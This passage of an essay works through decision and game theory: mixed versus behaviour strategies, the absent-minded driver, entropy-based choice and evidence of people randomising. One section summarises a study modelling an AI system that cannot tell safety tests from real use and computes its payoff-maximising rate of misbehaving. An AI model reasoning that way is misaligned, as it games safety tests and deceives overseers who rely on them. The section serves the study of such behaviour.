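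If Ann works backwards from the last choice, she plans "decline, but pick his event if I ever join" when q = 0.1, and "decline, but pick mine if I ever join" when q = 0.5. She gets 2 from either plan, and both lead to the same history. An observer who could see her whole plan would learn whether q is above 1/4, which the history doesn't reveal.

### Agents with bounded memory

In Kuhn's theorem, a behaviour strategy can use everything the agent remembers. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, consider players whose rules for choosing actions depend only on the current state and a fixed number of recent steps. A player with a mixed strategy draws one such rule before the match and keeps it throughout. They compare this with a behaviour strategy that averages the rules' action probabilities at every step, weighting each rule by its original probability of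 being drawn. They show that an opponent may earn different amounts against the two strategies when the game has several states or the rules use any memory.

Suppose a visitor gets utility 1 for passing through two doors in a row and 0 otherwise. If the doorkeeper draws once between "open every door" and "open none", with probability 1/2 each, the visitor's expected utility is 1/2. If the doorkeeper instead makes a fresh draw at each door, the visitor gets through both with probability 1/4, so the expected utility is 1/4.

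This doesn't contradict Kuhn's theorem, because his formula updates the weights. A visitor can reach the second door only if the doorkeeper drew "open every door", so the equivalent behaviour strategy opens the first door with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1. That strategy needs no memory, since the doorkeeper can see which door the visitor is at.

In other cases no bounded memory is enough. Suppose a player draws one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it in every round. One lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. Someone who doesn't know which coin it is should give heads a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.58 after one head, and about 0.64 after two. When there have been n more heads than tails, the odds in favour of the 70% coin are (7/3)ⁿ to 1. A behaviour strategy with the same outcome distribution has to keep track of n over the whole match, which it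 can't do by remembering only a fixed number of recent rounds.

Zhu and Lin also prove that in a repeated game with a single state, an opponent earns the same against a mixture of memoryless rules as against its averaged version. But their calculation assumes that the opponent also uses the same action probabilities in every round. Suppose a coin shows either heads every time or tails every time, with equal probability, and the opponent gets 1 for each correct guess. Over two rounds, always guessing heads earns 1 on average, just as it would against the averaged version, a fair coin tossed afresh each round. Guessing in the second round whatever the coin showed in the first earns an average of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 against the mixture, but only 1 against fresh tosses.

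Against an opponent who always guesses heads, the two strategies have equal expected total reward because the total is the sum of each round's reward, and each round shows heads half the time under both strategies. Their outcome distributions differ, however, because the mixed strategy never produces one head and one tail. If a utility function assigns 1 when both rounds show the same side and 0 otherwise, the mixed strategy has an expected utility of 1 and the other strategy has 1/2. Restricting utility functions to sums of step-by-step rewards can therefore hide differences that the profile theorem would reveal.

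### What utilities on histories assume

So far, chance has had known probabilities. In a game, how a player ranks their strategies also depends on what they believe the others will do. Perea asks whether putting utilities on histories assumes more than that the player cares only about histories. He starts with a player who has a ranking of their own strategies for every possible belief about the other players' strategies, and distinguishes two conditions:

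- Preference-based consequentialism: the ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities that each gives to the consequences, under the belief in question.
- Utility-based consequentialism: the rankings come from expected utility, with a utility function that depends only on the consequences.

The quarrel with Barbara illustrates both. You can stay, leave and slam the door, or leave quietly, and Barbara may or may not shout if you stay. Perea gives these utilities:

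| | Barbara would shout | Barbara would not shout |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Leave and slam the door | 3 | 2 |
| Leave quietly | 5 | 4 |

A utility function on histories represents your preferences, even though the table seems to show that you care about what Barbara would have done. Slamming the door leads to the same history in both columns but has utility 3 in one and 2 in the other. However, adding 1 to every number in the right-hand column raises the expected utility of all three strategies equally, so it changes no ranking. Slamming then has utility 3 in both columns, and leaving quietly has utility 5 in both.

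If we replace the 3 with a 6, no such adjustment works. Slamming is then better than leaving quietly by 1 if Barbara would have shouted, and worse by 2 if she wouldn't have. Adding a constant to a column doesn't change these differences, but under a utility function on histories they would be equal. The preferences violate both of Perea's conditions if consequences are histories, but satisfy both if consequences also include what Barbara would have done.

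Utility-based consequentialism always implies the preference-based kind. Perea uses a three-player game to show that the reverse can fail. Player 1 chooses a or b. After a, player 1 chooses c or d while player 2 chooses e or f. The game ends if they choose c and e, or d and f. Otherwise player 3 chooses g or h, without knowing what the others did. The table gives the history and player 1's utility for each combination of strategies.

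| Player 1's strategy | e and g | f and g | e and h | f and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | z1: −1 | z3: 0 | z1: 1 | z4: 0 |
| a, then d | z5: 0 | z2: 0 | z6: 0 | z2: 0 |
| b | z7: 0 | z7: 0 | z8: 0 | z8: 0 |

The "f and g" column suggests that player 1 considers z7 and z2 equally good, and the "f and h" column suggests the same of z2 and z8, so z7 and z8 should be equally good. But z7 is better than z1 by 1 in the "e and g" column, and z1 is better than z8 by 1 in the "e and h" column, so z7 should be better than z8 by 2. Therefore, no utility function on histories fits all four columns.

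Player 1 nevertheless satisfies preference-based consequentialism. That condition restricts player 1's rankings only when two different beliefs lead to the same probabilities over histories for each strategy being compared, which never happens here. For example, the distribution under b gives player 1's probability of g, and the distribution under "a, then c" gives the probabilities of "f and g" and "f and h". Together they determine the entire belief, so player 1's rankings can't violate the condition.

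What these preferences lack is additivity. Perea reads a difference in utility as the intensity of a preference between two consequences. Intensities are additive if the preference for x over y plus the preference for y over z equals the preference for x over z, by whatever route one makes the comparison. He proves two characterisations for rankings that come from expected utility and contain no weakly dominated strategy, when the consequences are histories:

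- A player is a utility-based consequentialist exactly when their intensities are additive and they are indifferent between strategies that they are certain will lead to the same history.
- A player is a preference-based consequentialist exactly when they have the same indifference and their intensities are additive within each pair of strategies taken separately.

The indifference condition is the preference version of the easy half of the profile theorem. When we assign a number to each history, we also assume additivity across all strategies at once.

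### When the two conditions coincide

Under the same assumptions, Perea proves that the two kinds of consequentialism are equivalent if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past choices, or if there are only two players and both have perfect recall.

His illustration of the proof has the same structure as the umbrella strategies. Player 1 asks one of two questions, and player 2 hears it and answers yes or no. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 would say yes to both questions or no to both, with equal probability. This corresponds to the mix of "always" and "never". Suppose instead player 1 believes that player 2 would say yes to exactly one question, with each equally likely. This corresponds to the mix of "only in rain" and "only in sunshine". Under both beliefs, each question gets a yes half the time, so a preference-based consequentialist must rank the questions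 in the same way. Since the ranking also comes from expected utility without weak dominance, this gives an equation between utility differences, which is what one needs to adjust the columns until utility depends only on the history.

The assumption about weak dominance excludes even the umbrella problem when the agent prefers taking the umbrella in rain and leaving it in sunshine. If we treat the weather as the other player, past choices are fully observed, but "only in rain" weakly dominates the other plans, so the theorem doesn't apply. Perea leaves open whether the result extends to such cases, and whether a single necessary and sufficient condition can replace his three.

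### Counting what would have happened

All these results depend on what counts as a consequence, and Perea considers both coarser and finer definitions. Players may care only about how much money they end up with, or, in chess, only about whether they win, draw or lose. Treating histories with the same outcome as a single consequence can make more strategies indistinguishable. For someone who cares only about whether they get wet, "only in rain" and "always take it" have the same expected utility under every remaining utility function.

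Adding detail to the consequences has the opposite effect. Suppose a consequence in the umbrella problem records the weather, the action, and what the agent would have done in the other weather. A utility function can then give 1 to acting the same way in both kinds of weather and 0 to acting differently. The mix of "always" and "never" earns 1, and the mix of "only in rain" and "only in sunshine" earns 0. In general, if each consequence records the whole plan that the agent drew, a utility function can give 1 to one plan and 0 to the others, and a strategy's expected utility is then the weight it puts on that plan. The profile therefore determines a mixed strategy completely. The profile also separates the four plans that begin with "stay in", and a utility function can make one of them uniquely best. By the linearity argument, a random strategy still can't be uniquely best.

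This added detail can also represent motives people do have, as in the quarrel with Barbara. Perea notes that psychological game theory allows for such motives by letting a player's utility depend on the others' full strategies, including what they would have done in situations that didn't arise.

The drawback is that preferences become harder to test and easier to explain away. If the agent draws a new plan every day, nobody can tell which of the two mixtures it uses from a record of the weather and the agent's actions, however long. In the extreme case, where every combination of strategies is its own consequence, any ranking that comes from expected utility counts as consequentialist. The preference about the door also violates a consistency condition of Hammond's, which requires a decision to depend only on the part of the decision tree that lies ahead. Once you have decided to leave,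 how Barbara would have responded to your staying is no longer in that part.

Mixed and behaviour strategies also cease to be interchangeable, even with perfect recall. A drawn plan specifies what the agent would have done in sunshine, but an agent that tosses a coin after seeing rain has no such plan. To assign it a consequence, we have to suppose either that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed in sunshine, or that only the probability of each result counts. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) raises a similar worry about the standard statement of consequentialism in ethics, which compares an action's consequences with those of its alternatives. Hájek thinks the statement makes no sense on one reading and relies on a "startling metaphysical presupposition" about counterfactuals on another. If we suppose that the coin would have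 landed the same way in both kinds of weather, the coin-tossing agent has the same extended profile as the mix of "always" and "never". If the two results are independent, it would have acted the same way only half the time, so its expected utility is 1/2 under the function that rewards acting the same way in both.

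## The absent-minded driver: a random strategy that is uniquely best

A random strategy can be uniquely best for an agent that may meet the same decision point twice without knowing it. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein. A driver leaves a bar to go home by highway. The second exit leads to her home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If she passes both, she can't turn back and has to sleep at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

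Both exits belong to a single decision point, so the driver has only two pure strategies. If she always exits she gets 0, and if she always continues she gets 1. Neither takes her home, since she would have to continue at one exit and leave at the next. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that she has no outside aid, such as a tally on the dashboard. The problem can arise even without a bad memory, because a driver who remembers every junction perfectly may still fail to work out that she has reached the seventeenth. In an interpretation that goes back to the mathematician John Isbell in 1957, the decision maker is an organisation that has to give the same instructions to agents who act at different times.

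### One probability used twice

Suppose the driver continues with probability p at each exit, with a fresh draw each time.

| History | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| leave at the first exit | 1 − p | 0 |
| continue, then leave | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| continue twice | p² | 1 |

Her expected utility is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². Tossing a fair coin at each exit therefore earns 1.25, which is already more than either pure strategy. To find the best p, rewrite the expression as

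4p − 3p² = 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)²

The square is zero at p = 2/3 and positive everywhere else, so continuing with probability 2/3 is the unique optimum, with an expected payoff of 4/3.

A mixed strategy can't do as well. If the driver draws "always continue" with probability w before she leaves the bar, and "always exit" otherwise, her expected payoff is w, which is at most 1. The linearity argument still holds for such mixtures, but it fails for behaviour strategies. With a behaviour strategy, the driver draws twice from the same decision point on the way home, so p enters the probability of getting home twice, and expected utility is not linear in p.

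### Payoffs for every probability

Every p strictly between 0 and 1 is uniquely best for some payoffs. Keep 0 for the first exit, set the second exit to 1, and let driving on be worth

c = 1 − 1/(2p)

A driver who continues with some probability q then has an expected utility of

q(1 − q) + cq² = q − q²/(2p) = p/2 − (q − p)²/(2p)

This is highest at q = p and nowhere else. The table gives some examples.

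| Probability to single out | Utility of driving on | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2/3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | 2/7 | 0.35 |

The row for 2/3 is the original problem with all its utilities divided by four. For p = 0.3, the expected utility is q − (5/3)q², which peaks at q = 0.3. The last row shows that expected utility can single out a 70/30 choice after all, if the agent may have to make the choice twice and can't tell the two occasions apart.

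These utility functions are also the only ones that work, apart from changes of scale and zero point. Let the three histories have utilities a, b and c, in the order of the first table. The driver's expected utility is a + (b − a)q − (b − c)q². It has a unique peak at a p strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when b > c and

(b − a)/(b − c) = 2p

Once a and b are fixed, this equation determines c. An observer who sees a driver maximise expected utility by continuing with probability 2/3 can infer that the motel's utility is a quarter of the way from that of the first exit to that of home. The umbrella plan, by contrast, left the observer with a cone of possible utility functions. A driver who always continues also reveals little, because if the two exits have utilities 0 and 1, any utility of at least 1/2 for driving on would make that strategy uniquely best.

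Such utility functions are not rare. A random strategy is uniquely best exactly when b is greater than a and c is less than the midpoint of a and b. If we draw all three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each condition holds with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so a random strategy is uniquely best with probability 1/4. In the coin problem, the corresponding probability was zero.

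### Outcome distributions on a curve

Let x be the probability that the driver leaves at the first exit, and y the probability that she gets home. These two numbers fix the outcome distribution, since the three probabilities add up to 1. For a behaviour strategy, x = 1 − p and y = p(1 − p), so

y = x(1 − x)

As p runs from 0 to 1, the outcome distribution moves along this parabola. Each p gives a different point, because x alone determines p.

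Unless all three utilities are equal, distributions with the same expected utility lie on a straight line in this picture. The tangent at any point of the parabola touches it only there. We can choose utilities that make this tangent a line of equal expected utility, with higher values on the side away from the parabola, and the strategy at that point is then uniquely best. In the coin problem, the outcome distributions form a straight segment, so a line that touches the segment at an interior point without crossing it must contain the whole segment.

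Mixtures of the two pure strategies never take the driver home, so they lie on the line y = 0, which meets the parabola only at its ends. Kuhn's equivalence therefore fails in both directions. No mixture of pure strategies gives the same outcome distribution as p = 2/3, and no behaviour strategy gives the same distribution as an even mixture of "always exit" and "always continue". An even mixture also requires the driver to remember at each exit which plan she drew. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, prefer behaviour strategies for forgetful players because mixed strategies require such memory.

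If the driver could remember a number, she could choose p at random at the bar. She could then reach any distribution between the parabola and the line y = 0. This wouldn't raise her best expected utility, since an average of values of 4p − 3p² can't exceed their maximum of 4/3. Each point on the parabola, including the pure strategies at its two ends, would still be uniquely best for some utility function, but by the linearity argument no point below it would be.

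### When forgetting gives no reason to randomise

Forgetting can make a random strategy better than every pure one only if the agent can visit the same decision point more than once in a single history. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, and prove that without it some pure strategy does at least as well as any given behaviour strategy, a result they credit to Isbell. If the agent's probabilities are held fixed at every decision point but one, expected utility is linear in the probabilities at that point, because each history contains at most one draw from it. The agent therefore loses nothing by always taking the best action there. Repeating this at every decision point produces a pure strategy that does at least as well as the original, so a random strategy can't be the unique optimum in such a problem.

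Take the agent that forgets whether it put on boots or sandals. Let it get 1 for boots with an umbrella or sandals without one, and 0 otherwise. If it chooses boots with probability p and the umbrella with probability q, its expected utility is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This surface is curved, but its formula has no p² or q² term, so it is linear in p for a fixed q and linear in q for a fixed p. Tossing a coin both times earns 1/2, while "boots, umbrella" earns 1. If the agent always wears the same shoes, it doesn't need to remember which ones it chose.

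Forgetting can still lower the agent's expected utility in such problems. Suppose the agent sees the weather, chooses its shoes, forgets both, and then decides whether to take an umbrella. It gets 1 for having an umbrella in rain or none in sunshine, and 0 otherwise. If rain has probability 1/2, the agent's expected utility is 1/2 whatever it does, even if it randomises, whereas with a memory it could get 1 every time. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that in problems with one player, imperfect recall lowers the best attainable expected utility only if the problem involves absentmindedness or chance. The driver's loss comes from absentmindedness alone. With perfect recall she would get home every time and receive 4, three times the best expected utility she can achieve without it.

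Conversely, any problem with absentmindedness has some utility function under which a random strategy beats every pure one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this by picking a history in which the agent acts differently on two visits to the same decision point, then assigning utility 1 to that history and 0 to all others. No pure strategy can produce this history, but any strategy that gives every action a positive probability sometimes will. For the driver, it is the history that ends at home, and the best strategy under this utility function is to toss a fair coin at each intersection.

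Not every random strategy in such a problem is uniquely best for some utility function. If the driver also has to choose between two beds at the motel, she makes that choice only once, so a 70/30 choice of bed can't be part of a unique optimum.

### Changing the plan at an exit

The driver makes all these calculations at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein called the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to change her plan when she reaches an exit, although she always knew she would reach one.

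Suppose she has planned to continue with probability 2/3. Over many trips, she would see the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so at an exit she gives probability 0.6 to its being the first. If she now chooses a new p for this exit and any later one, she expects

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, not 2/3. But if she continued less often, she would also have to revise her belief about where she is. The only probability of continuing that she would not want to change is 4/9.

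In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) object to the assumption that she can choose for both exits at once. They argue that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. At an exit, the driver decides only what to do there and takes her behaviour at the other exit as given. If she continues at the other exit with probability 2/3, leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

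But she has no reason to keep to exactly 2/3 either. If her behaviour at the other exit is held fixed, p affects only one choice, expected utility is linear in p, and every value of p is equally good. The optimum is unique only when she evaluates the plan as a whole.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described this reasoning in their original article and proved that every optimal strategy passes its test, but they do not accept that it is the only correct way to reason. In their reply to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should not treat a change of mind now as evidence of what she will do in identical circumstances later. They also criticise Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to replace the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. That game has an additional equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected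 payoff is 2, which no strategy of the original driver can achieve.

Another candidate comes from the comments on *the absent minded driver*, a forum post about the dispute. If the driver maximises her average expected payoff across the exits she reaches, weighting each exit by how often she is there, she should continue with probability about 0.53. One commenter points out that this counts a trip past both exits twice, although the driver receives only one payoff for it. The table compares the candidates by payoff per trip.

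| Rule | Probability of continuing | Expected utility from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan at the bar | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Best average over exits reached | 0.53 | 1.275 |
| No wish to change p for both exits | 4/9 | 1.185 |
| Best pure strategy | 1 | 1 |

The dispute doesn't affect the claim of representation, which concerns expected utility from the start of play. Neither side denies that 2/3 maximises it. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) likewise hold in *The Forgetful Passenger* that one should do what one planned.

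### Polynomials with several peaks

The driver's expected utility has one peak, but other problems with absentmindedness can have several. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) considers AI systems that can't distinguish a safety test from real use and don't remember earlier tests. All the tests and the real use then form one decision point.

Suppose a tester runs up to two tests. Before each one, the tester goes ahead with probability 4/5 and otherwise puts the system into use. The system gets 0 if it misbehaves in a test. In real use, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g each time, its expected utility is

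(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25) × (10 − 9g)

The first factor is the probability that it reaches real use. Always misbehaving earns 2, and always behaving well earns 1. The only optimal strategy is random, with g ≈ 0.55, and earns about 2.43.

Expected utility also has a much lower peak at g = 0, where it is 2. As g increases, it dips to about 1.998 before climbing. A system that always misbehaves would therefore gain nothing by behaving well just once. It has a 1/5 probability of already being in real use, where behaving well would lose it 9, so the expected loss is 1.8. If it was in the first test, it could misbehave in real use later, but the expected gain from this is only 1.6. "Always misbehave" therefore passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test even though it isn't the best plan.

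With imperfect recall, expected utility is always a polynomial in the probabilities of the behaviour strategy. Conversely, for any polynomial in variables between 0 and 1, there is a decision problem whose best strategy maximises it. Tewolde and colleagues credit this correspondence partly to work from 2020, possibly *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*. Because maximising polynomials is hard in general, finding the best strategy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

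Zheng and colleagues approach the problem by looking for proofs that no strategy can do better than a given value. For the driver, such a proof is the identity

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)²

A square is never negative, so no p gives an expected utility above 4/3. In general, their method expresses the gap between a proposed upper limit and the expected utility using sums of squares, with extra terms to keep the probabilities within their range. Allowing polynomials of higher degree gives tighter limits, which converge to the optimum. For almost all one-player problems, the limits reach it after finitely many steps.

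Tewolde and colleagues instead accept strategies that pass the one-action-at-a-time test, which are much easier to find. They compared methods on 61 problems, the largest with millions of possible situations. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the global optimum when it finishes, finished on only 28% of the problems. Regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, was usually much faster than standard gradient methods and found strategies that were at least as good. In the results they highlight, all these faster methods reached the optimum where it was known. But Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all these methods converge to a strategy that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

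## Objectives other than expected utility that single out a random choice

The absent-minded driver can have a uniquely best random strategy because she may randomise twice at the same decision point. For an agent that picks heads or tails only once, expected utility is linear in p, the probability of heads, so a 70/30 choice can be uniquely best only if the agent maximises something nonlinear in p. The nonlinearity can come from a bonus for randomness, from preferences that favour mixtures, or from an opponent who makes the agent consider the worst case.

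### Adding entropy

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a choice between heads and tails it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility plus entropy, with a utility of ln 0.7 for heads and ln 0.3 for tails. Collecting terms, the objective is

p ln(0.7/p) + (1 − p) ln(0.3/(1 − p))

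For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. The objective is therefore at most (0.7 − p) + (0.3 − (1 − p)) = 0 when p is strictly between 0 and 1, and it reaches 0 only at p = 0.7. Always picking heads (p = 1) scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.357, and never picking heads (p = 0) scores ln 0.3 ≈ −1.204. So 70/30 is the unique optimum. A 50/50 choice scores −0.087.

We can also work backwards from the strategy. The slope of the objective is zero when

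u(heads) − u(tails) = ln(p/(1 − p))

so 70/30 is optimal exactly when heads is worth ln(7/3), or about 0.847, more than tails. With any number of actions, the best probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, which is known as the logit rule. The utility of an action must then be the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. In a one-step choice, every strategy that gives all actions positive probability therefore matches exactly one utility function, up to that constant.

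The scale of the utilities now matters. Doubling the gap changes the odds from 7:3 to 49:9, so the agent picks heads about 84% of the time. An observer who doesn't know how much weight the agent gives to entropy still can't determine the scale. Pure strategies such as "always heads" are never optimal for finite utilities. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as p moves away from 0 or 1, so adding a little randomness to a pure strategy always improves the objective.

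Entropy is one of many possible bonuses. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies agents that maximise expected utility minus a convex penalty on each probability. A penalty of p ln p gives the entropy objective. The table shows the utility gap that makes a 70/30 split optimal under three penalties from this literature, and what happens when a third option attracts 20% of the choices.

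| Cost of probability p | Gap between heads and tails | Heads and tails after adding the third option |
|---|---|---|
| p ln p | 0.85 | 56% and 24% |
| p² | 0.80 | 60% and 20% |
| −ln p | 1.90 | 53.5% and 26.5% |

An observer who sees only the 70/30 choice can't tell these agents apart, but one who sees choices from several menus can. The entropy agent keeps the odds of heads to tails at 7:3 whatever else is on the menu. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a weaker version of this property for the whole class, assuming that every option has positive probability and that the data include all menus of two and three options. Choice frequencies then fit some cost function exactly when a single rescaling of the probabilities makes the ratio between any two options the same on every menu. The cost functions in their result must keep every probability above zero, as p ln p does. The quadratic cost doesn't,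 so it also allows pure strategies, and the agent always picks heads once the gap is 2 or more.

All these agents violate the independence axiom. If heads and tails are equally good, independence implies that every mixture of them is equally good too, but under the entropy objective a 50–50 mixture scores ln 2 higher than either side. This bonus applies only to the agent's own randomising, so the agent also prefers randomising itself to leaving the choice to a fair coin tossed by chance.

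### Chance moves and the utilities they leave open

In a problem with several steps, we can add up the entropy of the agent's choice at each decision point it reaches and take the average. Let σ be a behaviour strategy that gives every action positive probability, and let the utility of each history be ln S(h | σ), the logarithm of its strategy part. Any strategy ρ then scores

Σ P(h | ρ) × ln[S(h | σ)/S(h | ρ)], summed over the histories that ρ can produce

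The chance parts of P(h | σ) and P(h | ρ) are the same, so the ratio in brackets equals P(h | σ)/P(h | ρ). The inequality used for the coin shows that the score is at most 0 and equals 0 only if ρ is outcome-equivalent to σ. Every fully random behaviour strategy is therefore the unique optimum for some utility function.

That utility function is no longer the only one. For the agent that carries its umbrella with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in sunshine, the strategy fixes the utility gap between the more likely and less likely actions at ln 9 in rain and ln 4 in sunshine, but does not determine how the utilities of rainy and sunny histories compare. If the agent sees every chance event as it happens, each chance move with k possible results leaves k − 1 further constants free, because one can shift utility between the branches without changing their average. Without chance moves, the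 utility of a history must be the logarithm of its probability plus one constant.

This freedom doesn't affect what the umbrella agent does if it has to decide before seeing the weather, because that depends only on the two gaps. With a 50% chance of rain, its odds of taking the umbrella are √9 to √4, so it takes the umbrella 60% of the time.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use the entropy form to measure how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. For each attainable level of expected utility under a given utility function, they take the most random policy that attains it. In a one-step choice, these policies follow the logit rule with all utilities multiplied by a number β, which stands for the agent's competence. Of these policies, they then find the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.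 The system's score is the average log-probability that this policy gives to the system's actions, minus the average under uniformly random choice.

In their example, a mouse goes towards cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best fit, β = ln 2, reproduces the probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniformly random choice, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. By the same calculation, a 70/30 choice scores 0.08 for the goal of getting heads, and a 50/50 choice scores 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change a score, because the best-fitting β halves. Since β can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69.

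For longer problems, MacDermott and colleagues compute the policies backwards from the last step. They tested the measure in a small grid world, where an agent has to walk past a cliff to a goal square and wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. In one experiment, they replaced a share of an optimal policy's actions with random ones. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random actions to 0.20 with 50%, and to almost 0 with 70%. They also used a neural network to search for the highest-scoring utility function over states. Its score was 26.1, 2.9 and 0.1 at the same three levels of randomness.

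The other experiment kept the policies optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal region.

| Length of goal region | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the first column of scores as a decline, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of optimisation. However, the score rises again at the end. The other scores stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed at those squares alone. The search guarantees only a lower bound, which may be why its first entry is below 37.8.

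Random errors lower the score sharply, from 37.8 for an optimal policy with a single goal square to 2.4 for one with 10% random actions. This is probably because serious mistakes are rare under the logit rule, whereas these agents err as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A low score may therefore mean only that an agent's errors don't follow the logit pattern. The score also depends on which variables the utility function may use. If it may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the actions out.

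### Preferences for mixtures

The entropy agent values randomness whatever the prizes are. In 1985 the economist Mark Machina described a different reason to randomise. Someone may care only about the final probabilities of the prizes and still rank a mixture of two lotteries above both. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) develops this into a general model. The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and from each menu it chooses the mixture it ranks highest.

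One ranking of this kind multiplies two expected utilities. Let one utility function give 1 to heads and 0 to tails, and the other 2/7 to heads and 1 to tails. The value of picking heads with probability p is then

p × [(2/7)p + (1 − p)] = p − (5/7)p²

which has its only peak at p = 0.7. This is exactly the expected utility of the absent-minded driver whose payoffs single out 0.7, but here the agent draws only once, and the square comes from its preferences.

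Such an agent treats heads and tails as complements, which leads to choices that no random utility model allows. Suppose the menu also includes a ticket that gives nothing 2% of the time and otherwise runs a 70/30 draw between heads and tails. The agent ignores the ticket and picks heads 70% of the time, since its own mixture is slightly better. If tails is removed, heads alone is worth only 2/7, so the agent mostly takes the ticket and picks heads directly only about 11% of the time. Removing one option has made the agent less likely to pick another. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, if the ranking is continuous, an agent that randomises for any reason other than indifference must do this on some menu. The agents in Fudenberg and colleagues' model never do, although both models reward randomising.

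Fudenberg and colleagues also offer an interpretation of their model in which the agent doesn't want to randomise. Avoiding mistakes takes effort, and the agent stops when further care isn't worth the effort. If an observer sees the agent choose one option 70% of the time and another 30%, the agent may be randomising deliberately or tolerating errors.

Preferences for mixtures satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity but violate independence. They also violate a weaker condition called betweenness, under which a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. The survey *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) mentions the possibility of giving up completeness instead. People may toss a coin because they can't compare the options.

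Someone who prefers a mixture also needs a way to stick to its result. In the example above, tails is worth 0, so an agent whose draw comes up tails would rather draw again. *Deliberate Randomization under Risk* (Loseto and Lucia, 2023) notes this need for commitment. Its agents have several utility functions and judge each action by whichever function gives it the lowest value. With two actions and two utility functions, randomising is strictly better than both actions only if the utility functions disagree about which action is better. The best mixture is then unique, and both utility functions give it the same value.

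Loseto and Lucia apply this to games. Players with two utility functions each may strictly prefer to mix, instead of being indifferent as in an ordinary mixed equilibrium. One example is a coordination game in which matching on one action pays 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, matching on the other pays 1 and 3, and failing to match pays nothing. With their choice of utility functions, the game has eleven equilibria. Two are pure, and in four both players are indifferent. In another four, one player strictly prefers to mix, and in the last one both do. In matching pennies, no player can strictly prefer to mix. A player either wins or loses, so every increasing utility function ranks the actions by their chance of winning, and a player's two utility functions always give the same ranking.

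### Do people choose to randomise?

People often give different answers when they face the same choice again. To find out whether they do so on purpose, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, ten questions came up four times each, far apart and without warning. In one of the four repetitions, students could also pay one token (five cents) to have a coin toss decide between the two lotteries. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, which the students knew in advance. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so students couldn't offset a bad result in one round with a good result in another.

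When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did so when the repetitions were in a row. Twenty-nine percent paid for the coin at least once. Almost all the changes came in questions where neither option was clearly better, such as a choice between a lottery that pays 38 tokens with probability 3/4 and 77 otherwise, and one that pays 16 or 94 with equal probability. Most students who changed their answers when the repetitions were in a row said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. In a follow-up with one question and stakes ten times as high, half the participants changed their answers.

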